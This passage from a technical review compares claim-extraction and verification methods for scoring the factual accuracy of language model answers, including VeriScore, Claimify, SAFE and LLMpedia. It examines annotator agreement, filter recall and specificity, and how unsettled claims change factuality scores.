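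Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, filtered ready-made statements instead of new answers. They were assembling a test set for fact-checking models from 14 existing benchmarks, and some of the statements had no definite answer. They gave a language model each statement alone and asked for one of three labels:

- A verifiable statement makes a specific factual claim that a researcher could look up without further context.
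- An ambiguous statement sounds factual but lacks a crucial detail, such as which policy it concerns or when something happened.
- An unverifiable statement is an opinion, pure hypothesis, an incomplete fragment, or too broad to measure.

The prompt includes an instruction to avoid the first label if in doubt. This stage removed about 42% of the statements, including "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't indicate what "this" refers to.

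Some of those removals result more from how the filter works than from the statements themselves. The model did not receive the source document, which might have explained the pronoun. Claimify would first try to resolve it from the preceding sentences. The three-way label distinguishes a factual statement with a missing detail, which someone might repair, from an opinion, which no added detail would make checkable. But Seo and colleagues discarded both groups, so the distinction had no effect on what remained. Discarding both is reasonable for a test set, where losing an example matters little, but in a factuality score each discarded statement changes the denominator.

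The three-way prompt also treats fiction differently from VeriScore's. Its examples of verifiable statements include one that Achilles kills Hector in Book XXII of the *Iliad*. VeriScore's prompt excludes stories, but anyone can check a statement about a published story against the text. A model that applied VeriScore's rule too literally could drop correct and incorrect plot summaries alike.

A design like SAFE's, which extracts claims before filtering them, produces a list of rejected claims that someone could inspect, whereas VeriScore does not record them. But the extractor must first turn every opinion and piece of advice into a declarative sentence, which can make it look more factual. For example, "Try the soup" might become "The soup is recommended", which a filter could mistake for a factual claim.

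### How much each design removes

Metropolitansky and Larson ran several of these methods on the same 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers, using the same version of GPT-4o. The table shows the share of sentences in which each method found at least one factual claim.

| Method | Sentences kept | Claims extracted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98.7% | 24,185 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 71.5% | Labels only |
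| AFaCTA | 70.9% | Labels only |
| Claimify | 58.3% | 12,533 |
| VeriScore | 40.4% | 7,475 |

Their description of SAFE doesn't mention the relevance check, so its row probably reflects extraction alone. VeriScore and Claimify both aim to remove opinion, advice and speculation, but Claimify extracted about two-thirds more claims. Some of that gap comes from finer splitting, since Claimify averaged 3.31 claims per sentence kept and VeriScore 2.85, but most comes from sentences that only Claimify kept. These figures can't show which method was right without human labels.

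### One passage under two sets of rules

The following passage is invented. Suppose someone asks what to know before visiting the Rijksmuseum, and a chatbot replies:

"The Rijksmuseum is a magnificent museum in Amsterdam, and its main building opened in 1885. Book your ticket online before you go. Longer opening hours could make the galleries less crowded."

The outputs below are illustrative. They apply the published rules by hand, and a real model might respond differently.

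| Sentence | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|
| Museum and date | Two claims: the Rijksmuseum is a museum in Amsterdam; its main building opened in 1885 | Selection cuts "magnificent", and Decomposition produces the same two claims |
| Advice on tickets | "No verifiable claim." | Selection drops it as advice |
| Opening hours | "No verifiable claim.", because it is hypothetical | Selection drops it as speculation |

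Both methods end with two claims, and neither checks whether visitors need to book online. The advice to book online may be the most useful part of the answer, and it implies a checkable fact about how the museum sells tickets. But the passage doesn't state that fact, so neither set of rules clearly allows the extractor to add it.

The two methods would handle the first sentence differently if it said that the museum "moved into a building designed by Pierre Cuypers in 1885", where the year could apply to the move or to the design. Claimify might discard the entire sentence, including the clear statement that the museum is in Amsterdam, which would leave nothing to score. VeriScore has no step for ambiguity, so its model would probably choose one reading without indicating that it had.

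SAFE's relevance check could reverse the result for the original passage. Advice about tickets answers the visitor's question more directly than the year the building opened, so a model asked only about relevance might keep the advice, which is harder to verify, and reject the date.

### What becomes of the removed text

VeriScore, Claimify and SAFE exclude rejected text from the denominator of factual precision. If the chatbot had given the year as 1895, one of the two remaining claims would be false and the score would be 1/2, regardless of the advice and the speculation.

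In FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark for answers based on a supplied document, the judges instead pass statements that need no grounding in the document. If a claim-level score counted the two removed sentences as acceptable in this way, the score for the answer with the wrong year would rise from 1/2 to 3/4. FACTS Grounding avoids this inflation because it judges the answer as a whole, so one ungrounded claim is enough to fail it.

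The two treatments differ most for an answer that contains only advice, though neither assesses whether the advice is good. If the pipeline drops the advice, no claims remain and F1@K is zero. If the judges pass the advice, the answer has no ungrounded statements and succeeds, provided it also meets the benchmark's separate eligibility rule.

A pipeline could also report the removed text separately, and several already produce the information needed. Claimify labels some sentences "No verifiable claims" and others "Cannot be disambiguated", so a developer could publish a count of each alongside the score. Factcheck-GPT's labels would show how much of an answer was opinion and how much was questions or instructions. VeriScore's output would give only the number of sentences that yielded no claims.

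Counting whole sentences would still miss words removed from within a sentence. In the museum example, VeriScore drops "magnificent", but the sentence looks fully processed because it produced two claims. Claimify returns an edited sentence, which software could compare with the original to find the missing word.

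## How reliably do extractors draw the line?

VeriScore found claims in 40% of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers, while SAFE found claims in almost 99% of the same sentences. Judging which is closer to correct requires human labels, but people also disagree about which sentences are verifiable.

### How often people agree

Two people who label sentences without reading them will still agree on some. If each says "contains a claim" 63% of the time, they will agree on about 53% of the sentences by chance. Researchers therefore report agreement beyond chance. For two people, a common measure is Cohen's kappa:

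κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of items on which the two people agreed. E is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha has the same two reference points but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

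Alpha also works when several annotators each label only part of the data, as in the study by Metropolitansky and Larson. One author and two colleagues who had not worked on Claimify labelled sentences. They practised on 18 answers, discussing their disagreements after each of two rounds, and alpha rose from 0.44 to 0.54. It reached 0.72 on the other 378 answers, each of which two people labelled independently. All three knew the field, so the low starting figure suggests that people need practice to apply a definition of verifiability consistently.

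For Ni and colleagues, two doctoral students who knew the research on claim detection labeled 816 sentences from 2022 political speeches and 140 tweets about COVID-19. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on the speeches and 0.58 on the tweets. They disagreed mainly about sentences whose verifiability was ambiguous, and met afterwards to settle those labels.

The table shows estimates of how often annotators gave the same label in each case. The estimates assume that each annotator chose "claim" about as often as it appears in the final labels.

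| Text | Agreement beyond chance | Items with a claim | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot answers | α = 0.72 | 63% | 87% |
| Political speeches | κ = 0.69 | 64% | 86% |
| Tweets | κ = 0.58 | 81% | 87% |

The experts seem to have agreed on tweets about as often as on speeches. Kappa is lower for tweets because so many of them contain a claim, which means two people would agree on about 70% of tweets by chance. The lower kappa is therefore weak evidence that tweets are harder to label.

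In all three cases, people gave different labels to roughly one item in seven or eight. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators also recorded their confidence, and for the 82% of sentences where both were confident, alpha was 0.86. If claims are about as common among those sentences as among the rest, the annotators disagreed on 6% or 7% of the sentences they were both confident about and on roughly 40% of the other 18%, not far below the 50% that coin tosses would produce.

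### Models compared with experts

The two experts matched the settled labels for the speeches 92.8% of the time on average. This figure mostly follows from their agreement rate, since one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no label. AFaCTA running on GPT-4 matched the settled labels 86.3% of the time.

AFaCTA's errors were concentrated in the sentences on which its votes were split. Its accuracy was 98.5% when the votes were unanimous and 74.6% when they were not. The experts' accuracy fell much less between the same two groups of sentences, from 94.9% to 90.8%. In unanimous cases, GPT-4 sometimes counted very small or merely implied facts as claims, and it missed other claims for lack of context. About 97% of GPT-3.5's errors in unanimous cases were missed claims, partly because it required more detail than the definition does.

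Agreement among repeated runs of one prompt is a weaker signal than agreement among AFaCTA's steps. Ni and colleagues also put AFaCTA's simplest question to GPT-4 eleven times. Accuracy generally rose with the number of answers that agreed. All eleven agreed on 58% of the sentences, but they were right on only 84% of those. Ni and colleagues suggest that agreement among AFaCTA's steps may be more reliable because the steps approach a sentence from different angles. Claimify's vote among three runs of the same prompt may have the same limit as the repeated GPT-4 runs.

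### Six methods on the same sentences

Metropolitansky and Larson used their labels to compare Claimify with five other methods, running all six on GPT-4o. One of the five, DnD, splits sentences and adds missing context in a single prompt. The test sentences came from BingCheck, a public set of 396 Copilot answers. After the researchers removed unusable sentences, 5,900 remained, and 63% of them contained a claim.

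In this comparison, recall is the share of claim-containing sentences in which a method found at least one claim. It is unrelated to the claim target in F1@K. Specificity is the share of claim-free sentences that the method correctly left out. The last two columns apply these rates to 100 typical sentences, 63 with a claim and 37 without.

| Method | Recall | Specificity | Missed, of 63 | Wrongly admitted, of 37 |
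|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 4 | 4 |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 20 | 1 |
| AFaCTA | 94.5% | 59.8% | 3 | 15 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 96.1% | 56.5% | 2 | 16 |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 0 | 35 |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% | 0 | 36 |

SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without claims and extract something from nearly all such sentences. AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT are meant to separate fact from opinion, but they still accept about two-fifths of the sentences they should exclude.

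VeriScore errs in the opposite direction. It lets through only one of the 37 sentences it should exclude, as its designers intended, but it also skips 20 of the 63 sentences that contain a claim, nearly a third. Those sentences never reach the verifier, so an invented date in one of them doesn't lower the answer's score.

Claimify's errors are fewer and more balanced. It classified 91.8% of sentences correctly, compared with 81.6% for AFaCTA, 79.0% for VeriScore and 65.0% for SAFE. The F1 scores in the same comparison are less useful because F1, which combines recall with the share of kept sentences that contain a claim, doesn't count sentences correctly left out. A program that kept every sentence would have an F1 of about 77%, close to SAFE's 78.2% and VeriScore's 80.2%, so this measure makes VeriScore's filter seem almost useless.

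### Pieces of information within a sentence

An extractor can pick the right sentence and still extract the wrong part of it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". One extractor might produce two claims, that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Another might produce the claims that it has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Both extract claims from the sentence, but only the second keeps the numbers and leaves out the opinion.

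To measure this difference, the researchers had GPT-4o break each sentence into elements (single pieces of information) and label each one verifiable or unverifiable. They then used a second prompt to compare the elements with each method's claims. A verifiable element counted as captured if the claims stated or implied it. An unverifiable element counted against the method only if a claim stated it explicitly.

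Claimify captured 87.6% of the verifiable elements, SAFE 87.4% and VeriScore 56.1%. SAFE missed about one verifiable element in eight even though it extracted something from almost every sentence, so splitting a sentence into many short claims can still leave out some of its content. Specificity was 88.8% for Claimify, 96.9% for VeriScore and 26.2% for SAFE. SAFE's specificity was higher than at sentence level, probably in part because of the lenient rule for implied opinions.

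VeriScore missed 44 of every 100 verifiable elements. If elements were spread evenly across sentences, about 32 of those 44 would have been in sentences it skipped and about 12 in sentences it processed. Most of the misses therefore seem to come from skipping whole sentences.

Claims can also distort the text they come from. According to a GPT-4o check, the original text supported 99% of the claims from Claimify and VeriScore, 96.6% of SAFE's and 89.1% of DnD's. One faulty claim described critics of the Eiffel Tower as "present at the 1889 World's Fair", which the original text did not say.

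Missing context is a more common problem. If an extractor reduces a sentence about John Smith's podcast comments on electric vehicles to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find him opposing regulation of something else, and the verifier would reject a claim the writer never made. Metropolitansky and Larson tested for this by adding as much context as possible to each claim, searching again and comparing the two verdicts. With Google Search, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VeriScore's and 12.5% of SAFE's. Some of these changes may reflect different search results rather than missing context, but the methods differ much less here than in which sentences they keep.

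### Weaknesses in the comparison

The labels favour Claimify in at least two ways. When annotators disagreed outside the practice rounds, the author's label was used in two of the three groups of answers, where the author was also an annotator. In the third group, the author reviewed and decided the disputes. By the estimate above, such disputes affected about 13% of sentences, while Claimify's errors amount to 8%. An independent referee might have narrowed Claimify's ten-point lead over AFaCTA.

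Claimify's prompts also resemble the annotators' instructions and even share the example about Project Green. Claimify therefore followed nearly the same rules as the annotators who produced the answer key, while VeriScore followed different ones. The annotators' guidelines are also lenient toward sentences that mix fact and opinion. They accept one sentence because it contains the claim that "Jane Doe's approach includes embracing adaptability and prioritizing customer feedback". A stricter reader could call that claim too vague to check, and some of the 20 sentences VeriScore missed may be of this kind.

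Disputed labels can't explain how low SAFE's specificity is, and they can't fully explain VeriScore's low recall either. Even if VeriScore missed all 13 disputed sentences in every 100, and the author had labelled every one of them a claim, it would still have missed seven sentences in which both annotators saw a claim.

The sample excludes sentences that Claimify's own Disambiguation stage rejected, because it is impossible to know what the last stage would have extracted from them. This gives Claimify little advantage. It affects only about 1% of the sentences, and if every one had counted as a missed claim, Claimify's recall would have fallen from 93.9% to about 92%.

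The element results need more caution because Metropolitansky and Larson kept only the 81% of sentences for which GPT-4o's element labels and the human label agreed on whether the sentence contained anything verifiable. GPT-4o contradicted the human label on the other 19%, which is about the error rate of AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT. Excluding those sentences was sensible because their labels conflicted, but it probably removed many of the hardest cases, so the element results describe performance on the easier part of the data.

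The same model, GPT-4o, also extracted the claims, listed the elements and decided which ones the claims captured. The authors checked a random sample of 80 sentences by hand and found all the elements acceptable in 76. They disagreed with 25 of 806 decisions about whether the claims captured an element. In 24 of these, the model had given credit for something the claims did not fully state, such as a link between music and dopamine that no single claim made. True coverage may therefore be slightly lower for every method.

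All of these results come from one set of answers, which Copilot wrote from web search results. They can't show how the methods would perform on political speeches, personal stories or fiction.

### Why raters preferred VeriScore

Song and colleagues had earlier compared VeriScore with SAFE on more varied writing, and raters preferred VeriScore's claims by a wide margin. The study used 15 texts from each of eight sources, including Wikipedia, story prompts, personal anecdotes and history forums. GPT-4 extracted claims from half the texts using both methods, and Claude 3 did the same for the other half. Three raters each compared the two lists for every text, giving 360 judgements. They chose SAFE's list only 26 times and described 19 of those choices as marginal. All three raters agreed on 99 of the 120 texts, and the published counts imply that SAFE won a majority on at most five.

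Song and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.77. This matches their counts only if chance agreement was about 50%, as it would be if the two lists appeared in random order and kappa was calculated from the position each rater chose. If kappa was calculated from the method each rater chose, chance agreement would be 87%, because nearly every vote went to VeriScore. Kappa would then be about 0.13 despite the raters' near-unanimity, so the one-sided vote is better evidence than the kappa.

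This result seems to conflict with VeriScore's 67.8% recall because the two studies measured different things. Song and colleagues asked raters to choose the list with the most verifiable content and the least unverifiable content. Raters can easily spot bad claims in a list, such as SAFE's "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes", but to notice an omission they have to go back through the text and look for what the list lacks. Nobody counted omissions, so a short list with few bad claims could win even if it left out a good deal.

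The choice of texts also favoured VeriScore, because SAFE extracts everything, which causes the most problems in stories and anecdotes. But raters preferred VeriScore's claims even for biographies, so the mix of texts can't fully explain their preference.

Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money. This probably made little difference, because the check targets irrelevant claims rather than unverifiable ones and also discards some verifiable claims.

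VeriScore's filter should keep fewer claims from fiction than from other kinds of text. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some of the few claims it extracts from stories may be unverifiable, but they consider this a minor problem because factual accuracy matters less in creative writing. That is reasonable for a benchmark of factual questions, and they left the stories out of their main ranking. But VeriScore extracts only about one claim per story, so a single mistake could determine a story's precision score. If it mistook a fictional character's journey for a real event and extracted nothing else, precision would be 0% or 100%, depending on what the search found.

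### Duplicates and omissions

An accurate claim list must leave out duplicates as well as unverifiable claims. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, inspected 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from one 19-sentence answer and found 39 problems, a rate of 68%. Some claims were unverifiable, which by their definition includes predictions, advice, tautologies and statements too ambiguous to check. Others were duplicates. For example, SAFE extracted both "A priori knowledge is justified using reason" and "A priori knowledge is based on pure reason" from an explanation of two kinds of knowledge.

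One answer is far too small a sample to estimate an error rate, and the 68% combines faults that affect the score differently. An opinion that the verifier rejects lowers the score, while a duplicate of a true claim raises it.

Wan and colleagues asked another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to list the claims VeriScore's extractor had missed. The missed claims equaled 9.5% to 18.7% of the number extracted, depending on which model had written the answers. Metropolitansky and Larson's element results imply a much larger loss. If VeriScore captures 56 verifiable elements and misses 44, the missed elements equal about 79% of those captured.

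Different texts and units explain some of this gap, but the procedure probably matters too. Metropolitansky and Larson listed everything in a sentence before checking what the claims captured. Gemini had to identify missing claims without such a list, and a model can easily overlook the same details as the extractor. Its explanations are also doubtful, because it attributed more than half of the missing claims to a relevance check that VeriScore does not have.

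Wan and colleagues also compared each pipeline's claim count with a human reference. To build the reference, ten annotators corrected FaStfact's claim lists for 400 answers by removing, rewriting and adding claims. The corrected lists averaged about 18 claims. FaStfact's count differed from the corrected count by 3.4 claims on average, VeriScore's by 7.3 and SAFE's by 14.3.

SAFE's gap is large for lists of that length. FaStfact's advantage is harder to interpret because the annotators started from its output and left about 87% of its claims unchanged. They might have produced quite different lists if they had started from VeriScore's claims or from scratch. An extractor can also produce the right number of claims with the wrong content, for example by missing five facts and adding five opinions.

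### Newer extractors

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a more capable model might make fewer mistakes with the same prompts. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on newer extractors, though none of the models tested is from 2026. It checks statements in peer reviews of scientific papers against the papers themselves. The researchers compared the claims from five extractors with a reference list written by a language model. Precision is the share of extracted claims that matched the reference list, and recall is the share of reference claims that the extractor found.

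| Extractor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fenice | 0.872 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.889 | 0.587 |
| Gemma | 0.868 | 0.762 |
| o4-mini | 0.990 | 0.817 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.994 | 0.849 |

The two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, did best, and the differences in recall are large. But one of them was scored against reference claims it had written itself. That model is identified as o4-mini in one place in the paper and as GPT-5-mini in another. GPT-5-mini also judged whether claims matched. A person repeated 150 of those judgements and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 89% of them, so small differences in the table mean little.

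More importantly, the comparison doesn't measure whether an extractor leaves out unverifiable content. If the reference list contains a reviewer's opinion, an extractor gains credit for including it. High scores show only that an extractor can reproduce another model's claim list.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues built their test set with Qwen3-4B because it was cheap and anyone could rerun it. They then removed rhetorical questions, speculation and other unverifiable remarks. A model they used to classify the 800 claims in the finished set still labelled 356 of them (44.5%) subjective, including judgements about a paper's novelty or significance. The model may have mislabelled some claims, but the result suggests that much opinion can survive both extraction and later filtering.

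## What happens to checkable claims that the evidence cannot settle?

A claim can pass every filter for unverifiable content and still get no verdict, because the filters run before the search for evidence. If the search finds nothing decisive, the claim is inconclusive, and the pipeline's designer must decide how to score it. That decision can change the overall score more than filtering out opinions does.

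### How a claim ends up without a verdict

VeriScore's verifier compares each claim with the titles and snippets of up to ten Google results. Song and colleagues treat a claim as a set of parts. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California", for example, has three parts: the founding, the year and the place. They define the verdicts as follows:

- **Supported:** every part has support from at least one result, and no result contradicts any part.
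- **Contradicted:** at least one part has evidence against it and none for it.
- **Inconclusive:** at least one part has no evidence either way, or has evidence on both sides.

The last two definitions overlap. If the results contradict the year and don't mention the place, the claim fits both.

Longer claims are harder to confirm because every part needs support. If a search has an independent 90% chance of supporting each part, a claim with five parts has only a 59% chance of passing. In samples of 200, claims from FActScore's biographies averaged 7 words, while claims from GPT-4's answers to everyday "explain it simply" questions averaged 12.

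Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims, each against its own search results, to see how often each verdict occurs. GPT-4 had extracted the claims from language models' answers in several domains. All three annotators labelled the same 50 claims and agreed on 41 of them. Each labelled another 90 alone.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
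| Inconclusive, no evidence on some part | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive, evidence on both sides | 7 | 2.2% |

About 42% of the claims were inconclusive, nearly always because evidence was missing rather than conflicting. Some were too vague to check, such as "Martha had passed away", which doesn't identify Martha, possibly because the extractor dropped her surname. For others, the search results left part of the claim unconfirmed. For example, searches found pages about a Stanford laboratory and persuasive technology, but none confirmed that the laboratory intended to create positive behaviour change.

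Some claims depend on a link that doesn't appear in any single source. For the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, no search result mentioned both the tigers and the era. A reader could infer another claim, that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge, only from many documents.

To see whether the snippets were too short, Song and colleagues checked 15 randomly chosen inconclusive claims by hand. The full web page confirmed one, about Google's software framework Angular. Two were too vague to check, including one about unnamed archaeologists who found Roman weapons near the Colosseum. The researchers searched again for the other 12 and found only a popular science article that weakly contradicted a claim about batteries, which left 13 of the 15 unsettled. Reading full pages alone would probably not have helped much, though the sample is small and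 a current research agent might settle more than these 2024 searches did.

### Counting missing evidence as error

Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". By the annotators' labels, 144 of the 320 claims would be unsupported, and 135 of those (94%) were inconclusive. A low VeriScore may therefore reflect gaps in the search results far more than proven mistakes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model invented an unsupported claim.

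They also say that language models performed worse when asked for three verdicts instead of two. But their appendix describes GPT-4o's three-way labels as the most balanced, and they trained a smaller verifier on such labels after merging two of the three categories. GPT-4o marked 75% of the 13,403 claims in that training data as supported, while the annotators marked 55% of theirs as supported. The gap may exist because the two sets of claims came from different answers, but GPT-4o may also have marked claims as supported that people would have called inconclusive.

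### Keeping missing evidence separate

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, reported missing evidence separately from error. They had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then audited a sample. The largest collection, about a million articles, came from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and grew by following the links in each article to new subjects. An article's depth is the number of links between it and the first one, and deeper subjects tend to be more obscure.

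For the audit, another model, GPT-4.1-nano, was instructed to extract up to ten claims from each sampled article, leaving out opinions, hypotheticals and hedged statements. Software then fetched the subject's Wikipedia page using only the subject's name, so the article couldn't influence the evidence used to check it. GPT-4.1-nano labelled each claim supported, refuted or insufficient. The rates below are averages across articles and cover only those whose subjects have a Wikipedia page.

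| Depth | Articles with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The supported share, which Saeed and Razniewski call the true rate, falls from 94% to 56%, while the refuted share never exceeds 2%. The first row covers only ten articles, but the true rate still falls by almost 29 points between depths two and six.

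The figures don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evidence just doesn't cover its true claims about them. The refuted share includes only falsehoods that Wikipedia contradicts, and an invented detail about a minor engineer would usually be labelled insufficient. If the labels are right, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 56% to 99% at depth six, compared with 94% to 98% at depth one. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a later paper on the project's website, more cautiously describes insufficient claims as either obscure knowledge or plausible invention.

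They link the rise in insufficient claims to the falling share of subjects with a Wikipedia page. But every claim in the table concerns a subject that has a page, so missing pages can't be the direct cause. A possible explanation is that obscure subjects have shorter pages. The rates still understate the problem because they omit articles whose subjects have no page, including nearly half of those sampled at depth six. If all the claims in those omitted articles counted as insufficient, the rate at that depth would be about 29%.

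The very low refuted share also depends on the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano. One person reviewed 99 of its Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and judged only 24 of the 99 claims to be refuted, so at least nine of the model's 33 refutations were wrong. Agreement on the other two labels was about 88% to 94%. A check this small can't confirm a rate near 1%. If the model missed a real contradiction in two of every 100 claims, the refuted share at depth six would be about 3%.

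Whether the evidence for a claim is insufficient also depends on the source. For an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four claims, refuted none and left six unsettled. Saeed and Razniewski show on the project's website that selected web sources then supported five of those six. This gain was unusually large. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, web sources left 42.8% of claims with insufficient evidence and Wikipedia left 30.5%, although the two figures cover different subsets of the articles.

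### Evidence cited elsewhere in the text

A claim can also go unchecked because its source is cited in an earlier sentence. Many checkers examine only sentences with a citation, but writers rarely repeat a citation in every sentence. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in reports from deep research systems, which search the web and write long documents with citations. In one example from the paper, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%, then explains the increase in the next sentence without another citation.

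Only 62.5% of the verifiable claims in the reports that Han and colleagues evaluated had their own citation, so a checker that relies on each claim's own citation could assess at most that share. They therefore use a language model to find the earlier sentence that an uncited claim depends on, and check the claim against that sentence's source. Allowing for the model's mistakes, they estimate that this raises the share to about 91%, so it finds a source for roughly three-quarters of the uncited claims.

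Both percentages exclude factual claims with no recoverable source. The last claim in the solar example, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, has no citation anywhere. Han and colleagues agree that such a claim needs outside evidence, but they leave it out of their factuality score and count it only against a separate measure of how much of the report has evidence.

For claims with a source, the label "not supported" also covers cases where the source is irrelevant or lacks the information, so, as in VeriScore, false claims and claims with missing evidence get the same label. Claims whose source page won't open get a separate label. But the factuality formula divides supported claims by all verifiable claims, so, taken literally, a claim whose source is behind a paywall lowers the score as much as a claim with a wrong number.

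### One text, three scores

Suppose a text contains 100 checkable claims, of which the evidence supports 60, refutes 5 and leaves 35 unsettled. Counting the unsettled claims as errors gives a score of 60/100, or 0.60, while dropping them gives 60/65, or about 0.92. A third option is to report the unsettled share separately, giving 60% supported, 5% refuted and 35% unsettled.

The choice can also change which of two texts ranks higher. The table adds a second text with no unsettled claims.

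| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60 | 90 |
| Refuted | 5 | 10 |
| Unsettled | 35 | 0 |
| Score with unsettled claims as errors | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Score with unsettled claims dropped | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Dropping unsettled claims puts the first text slightly ahead, although a reader could confirm far more of the second. The same choice affects comparisons between real models. Saeed and Razniewski sampled 1,000 articles from each of two models, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. When unsettled claims were dropped, GPT-5-mini scored 97.8% and Llama 94.1%, a gap of less than 4 points. When those claims were counted against the model, the scores were 78.6% and 64.5%, a gap of 14 points.

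Counting unsettled claims as errors makes sense when readers need documented support, as in a medical answer or a research report. It also penalises invented details that no source discusses. But the score falls when the search is poor or the subject is obscure, even if every claim is true. Giving all models the same questions and search tool reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one model may choose details that are less well documented than another's.

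If unsettled claims are dropped, the score measures only how often a text conflicts with a source on subjects the source covers. An editor looking for contradictions with an official record might want this number, but it is misleading as a general measure of accuracy. Under this rule, the article on the linguistics meeting scored 100% against Wikipedia, although Wikipedia supported only four of its ten claims.

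Reporting the unsettled share separately is the best default for published evaluations, since readers can calculate either of the other scores from the counts. But the counts alone don't rank systems, because someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize unsettled claims. Separate reporting also requires a verifier that can reliably tell a contradiction from missing evidence, which GPT-4.1-nano's mistaken refutations suggest is difficult.

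A stricter filter at extraction would not solve the problem. The extractors that produced VeriScore's 320 claims and the LLMpedia claims were instructed to leave out opinions and hypotheticals, but around two-fifths of the VeriScore claims were still inconclusive. Better filtering could remove vague claims like the one about Martha. To remove the rest, an extractor would have to predict what a search will find, and it might also drop invented details.

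## What do the scores leave unmeasured?

A claim-level score covers only the sentences from which an extractor takes a claim. The share of an answer left unscored depends largely on what the user asked for, and it often includes the sentences the user will act on.

### How much text is left out

In the Copilot answers that Metropolitansky and Larson labelled, 37% of sentences contained no factual claim, so even a perfect extractor would leave them unscored. VeriScore skips about 56% of the sentences because it also misses many that do contain a claim.

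Song and colleagues compared tasks by the number of claims VeriScore extracted per sentence. The last column below is a rough estimate of the share of sentences that produced at least one claim. It assumes that each of those sentences produced 2.85 claims, VeriScore's average on the Copilot answers.

| Task | Claims per sentence | Estimated share of sentences scored |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.03 | 1% |
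| Everyday chatbot conversations | 0.92 | 32% |
| Explanations for lay readers | 1.71 | 60% |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 | 67% |
| Biographies | 2.08 | 73% |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 | 81% |

A 20-sentence biography would yield about 42 claims, and a chat answer of the same length about 18. Both receive scores on the same scale, but the chat score probably reflects only six or seven of the 20 sentences. This estimate could be well off for any one task, because a biography sentence may hold more facts than a chat sentence. Still, a score covers less of the answer when the extractor finds fewer claims per sentence.

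Model rankings offer a hint that this matters. Song and colleagues ranked 16 models on each of six tasks and compared each ranking with the overall one using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.83 for biographies and 0.56 for everyday chat. Ignoring ties, the biography ranking reversed about 10 of the 120 pairs and the chat ranking about 26.

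The low figure for chat may have little to do with excluded content. Each task had only 50 prompts, and five models scored between 51.4 and 51.7 on chat, so a few different answers could have reordered them. Biography scores ranged over 52 points and chat scores over 27, so biographies have more influence on the average that both rankings are compared with. Tau also does not rise steadily with the number of claims per sentence. Book continuations had the most, but their tau was 0.73, below the 0.82 for lay explanations.

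### What the missing sentences do

Filters remove several kinds of sentence, which readers use for different purposes. The invented examples in this table could all come from one answer to someone with torn knee cartilage who asks whether to have surgery.

| Kind of content | Example | What the reader uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Try physiotherapy before you agree to an operation." | Deciding what to do |
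| Value judgement | "A few weeks of exercises is a small price to pay." | Weighing costs against benefits |
| Interpretation | "Your symptoms suggest the tear isn't the main problem." | Applying general facts to one case |
| Framing sentence | "This comes down to how active you want to be." | Deciding which facts matter |
| Conclusion | "On balance, waiting makes more sense." | Combining the facts into an answer |
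| Limit of the answer | "I can't judge the tear from a description." | Deciding how far to rely on the rest |

Some of these sentences are harder to assess than others. A surgeon who examined the knee could judge whether the interpretation was right, though nobody could check it with a web search. The value judgement depends on how much the patient minds exercise or fears an operation. Published filters would probably drop both, and someone reading the score can't tell the two kinds of omission apart.

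Dropping conclusions is easy to justify when they only repeat earlier facts. But "On balance, waiting makes more sense" adds a judgment about how much weight each fact deserves, and an answer can get every fact right and still weigh them badly. The statement about limits protects the patient from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but including it doesn't change an answer's score.

### The same facts with opposite advice

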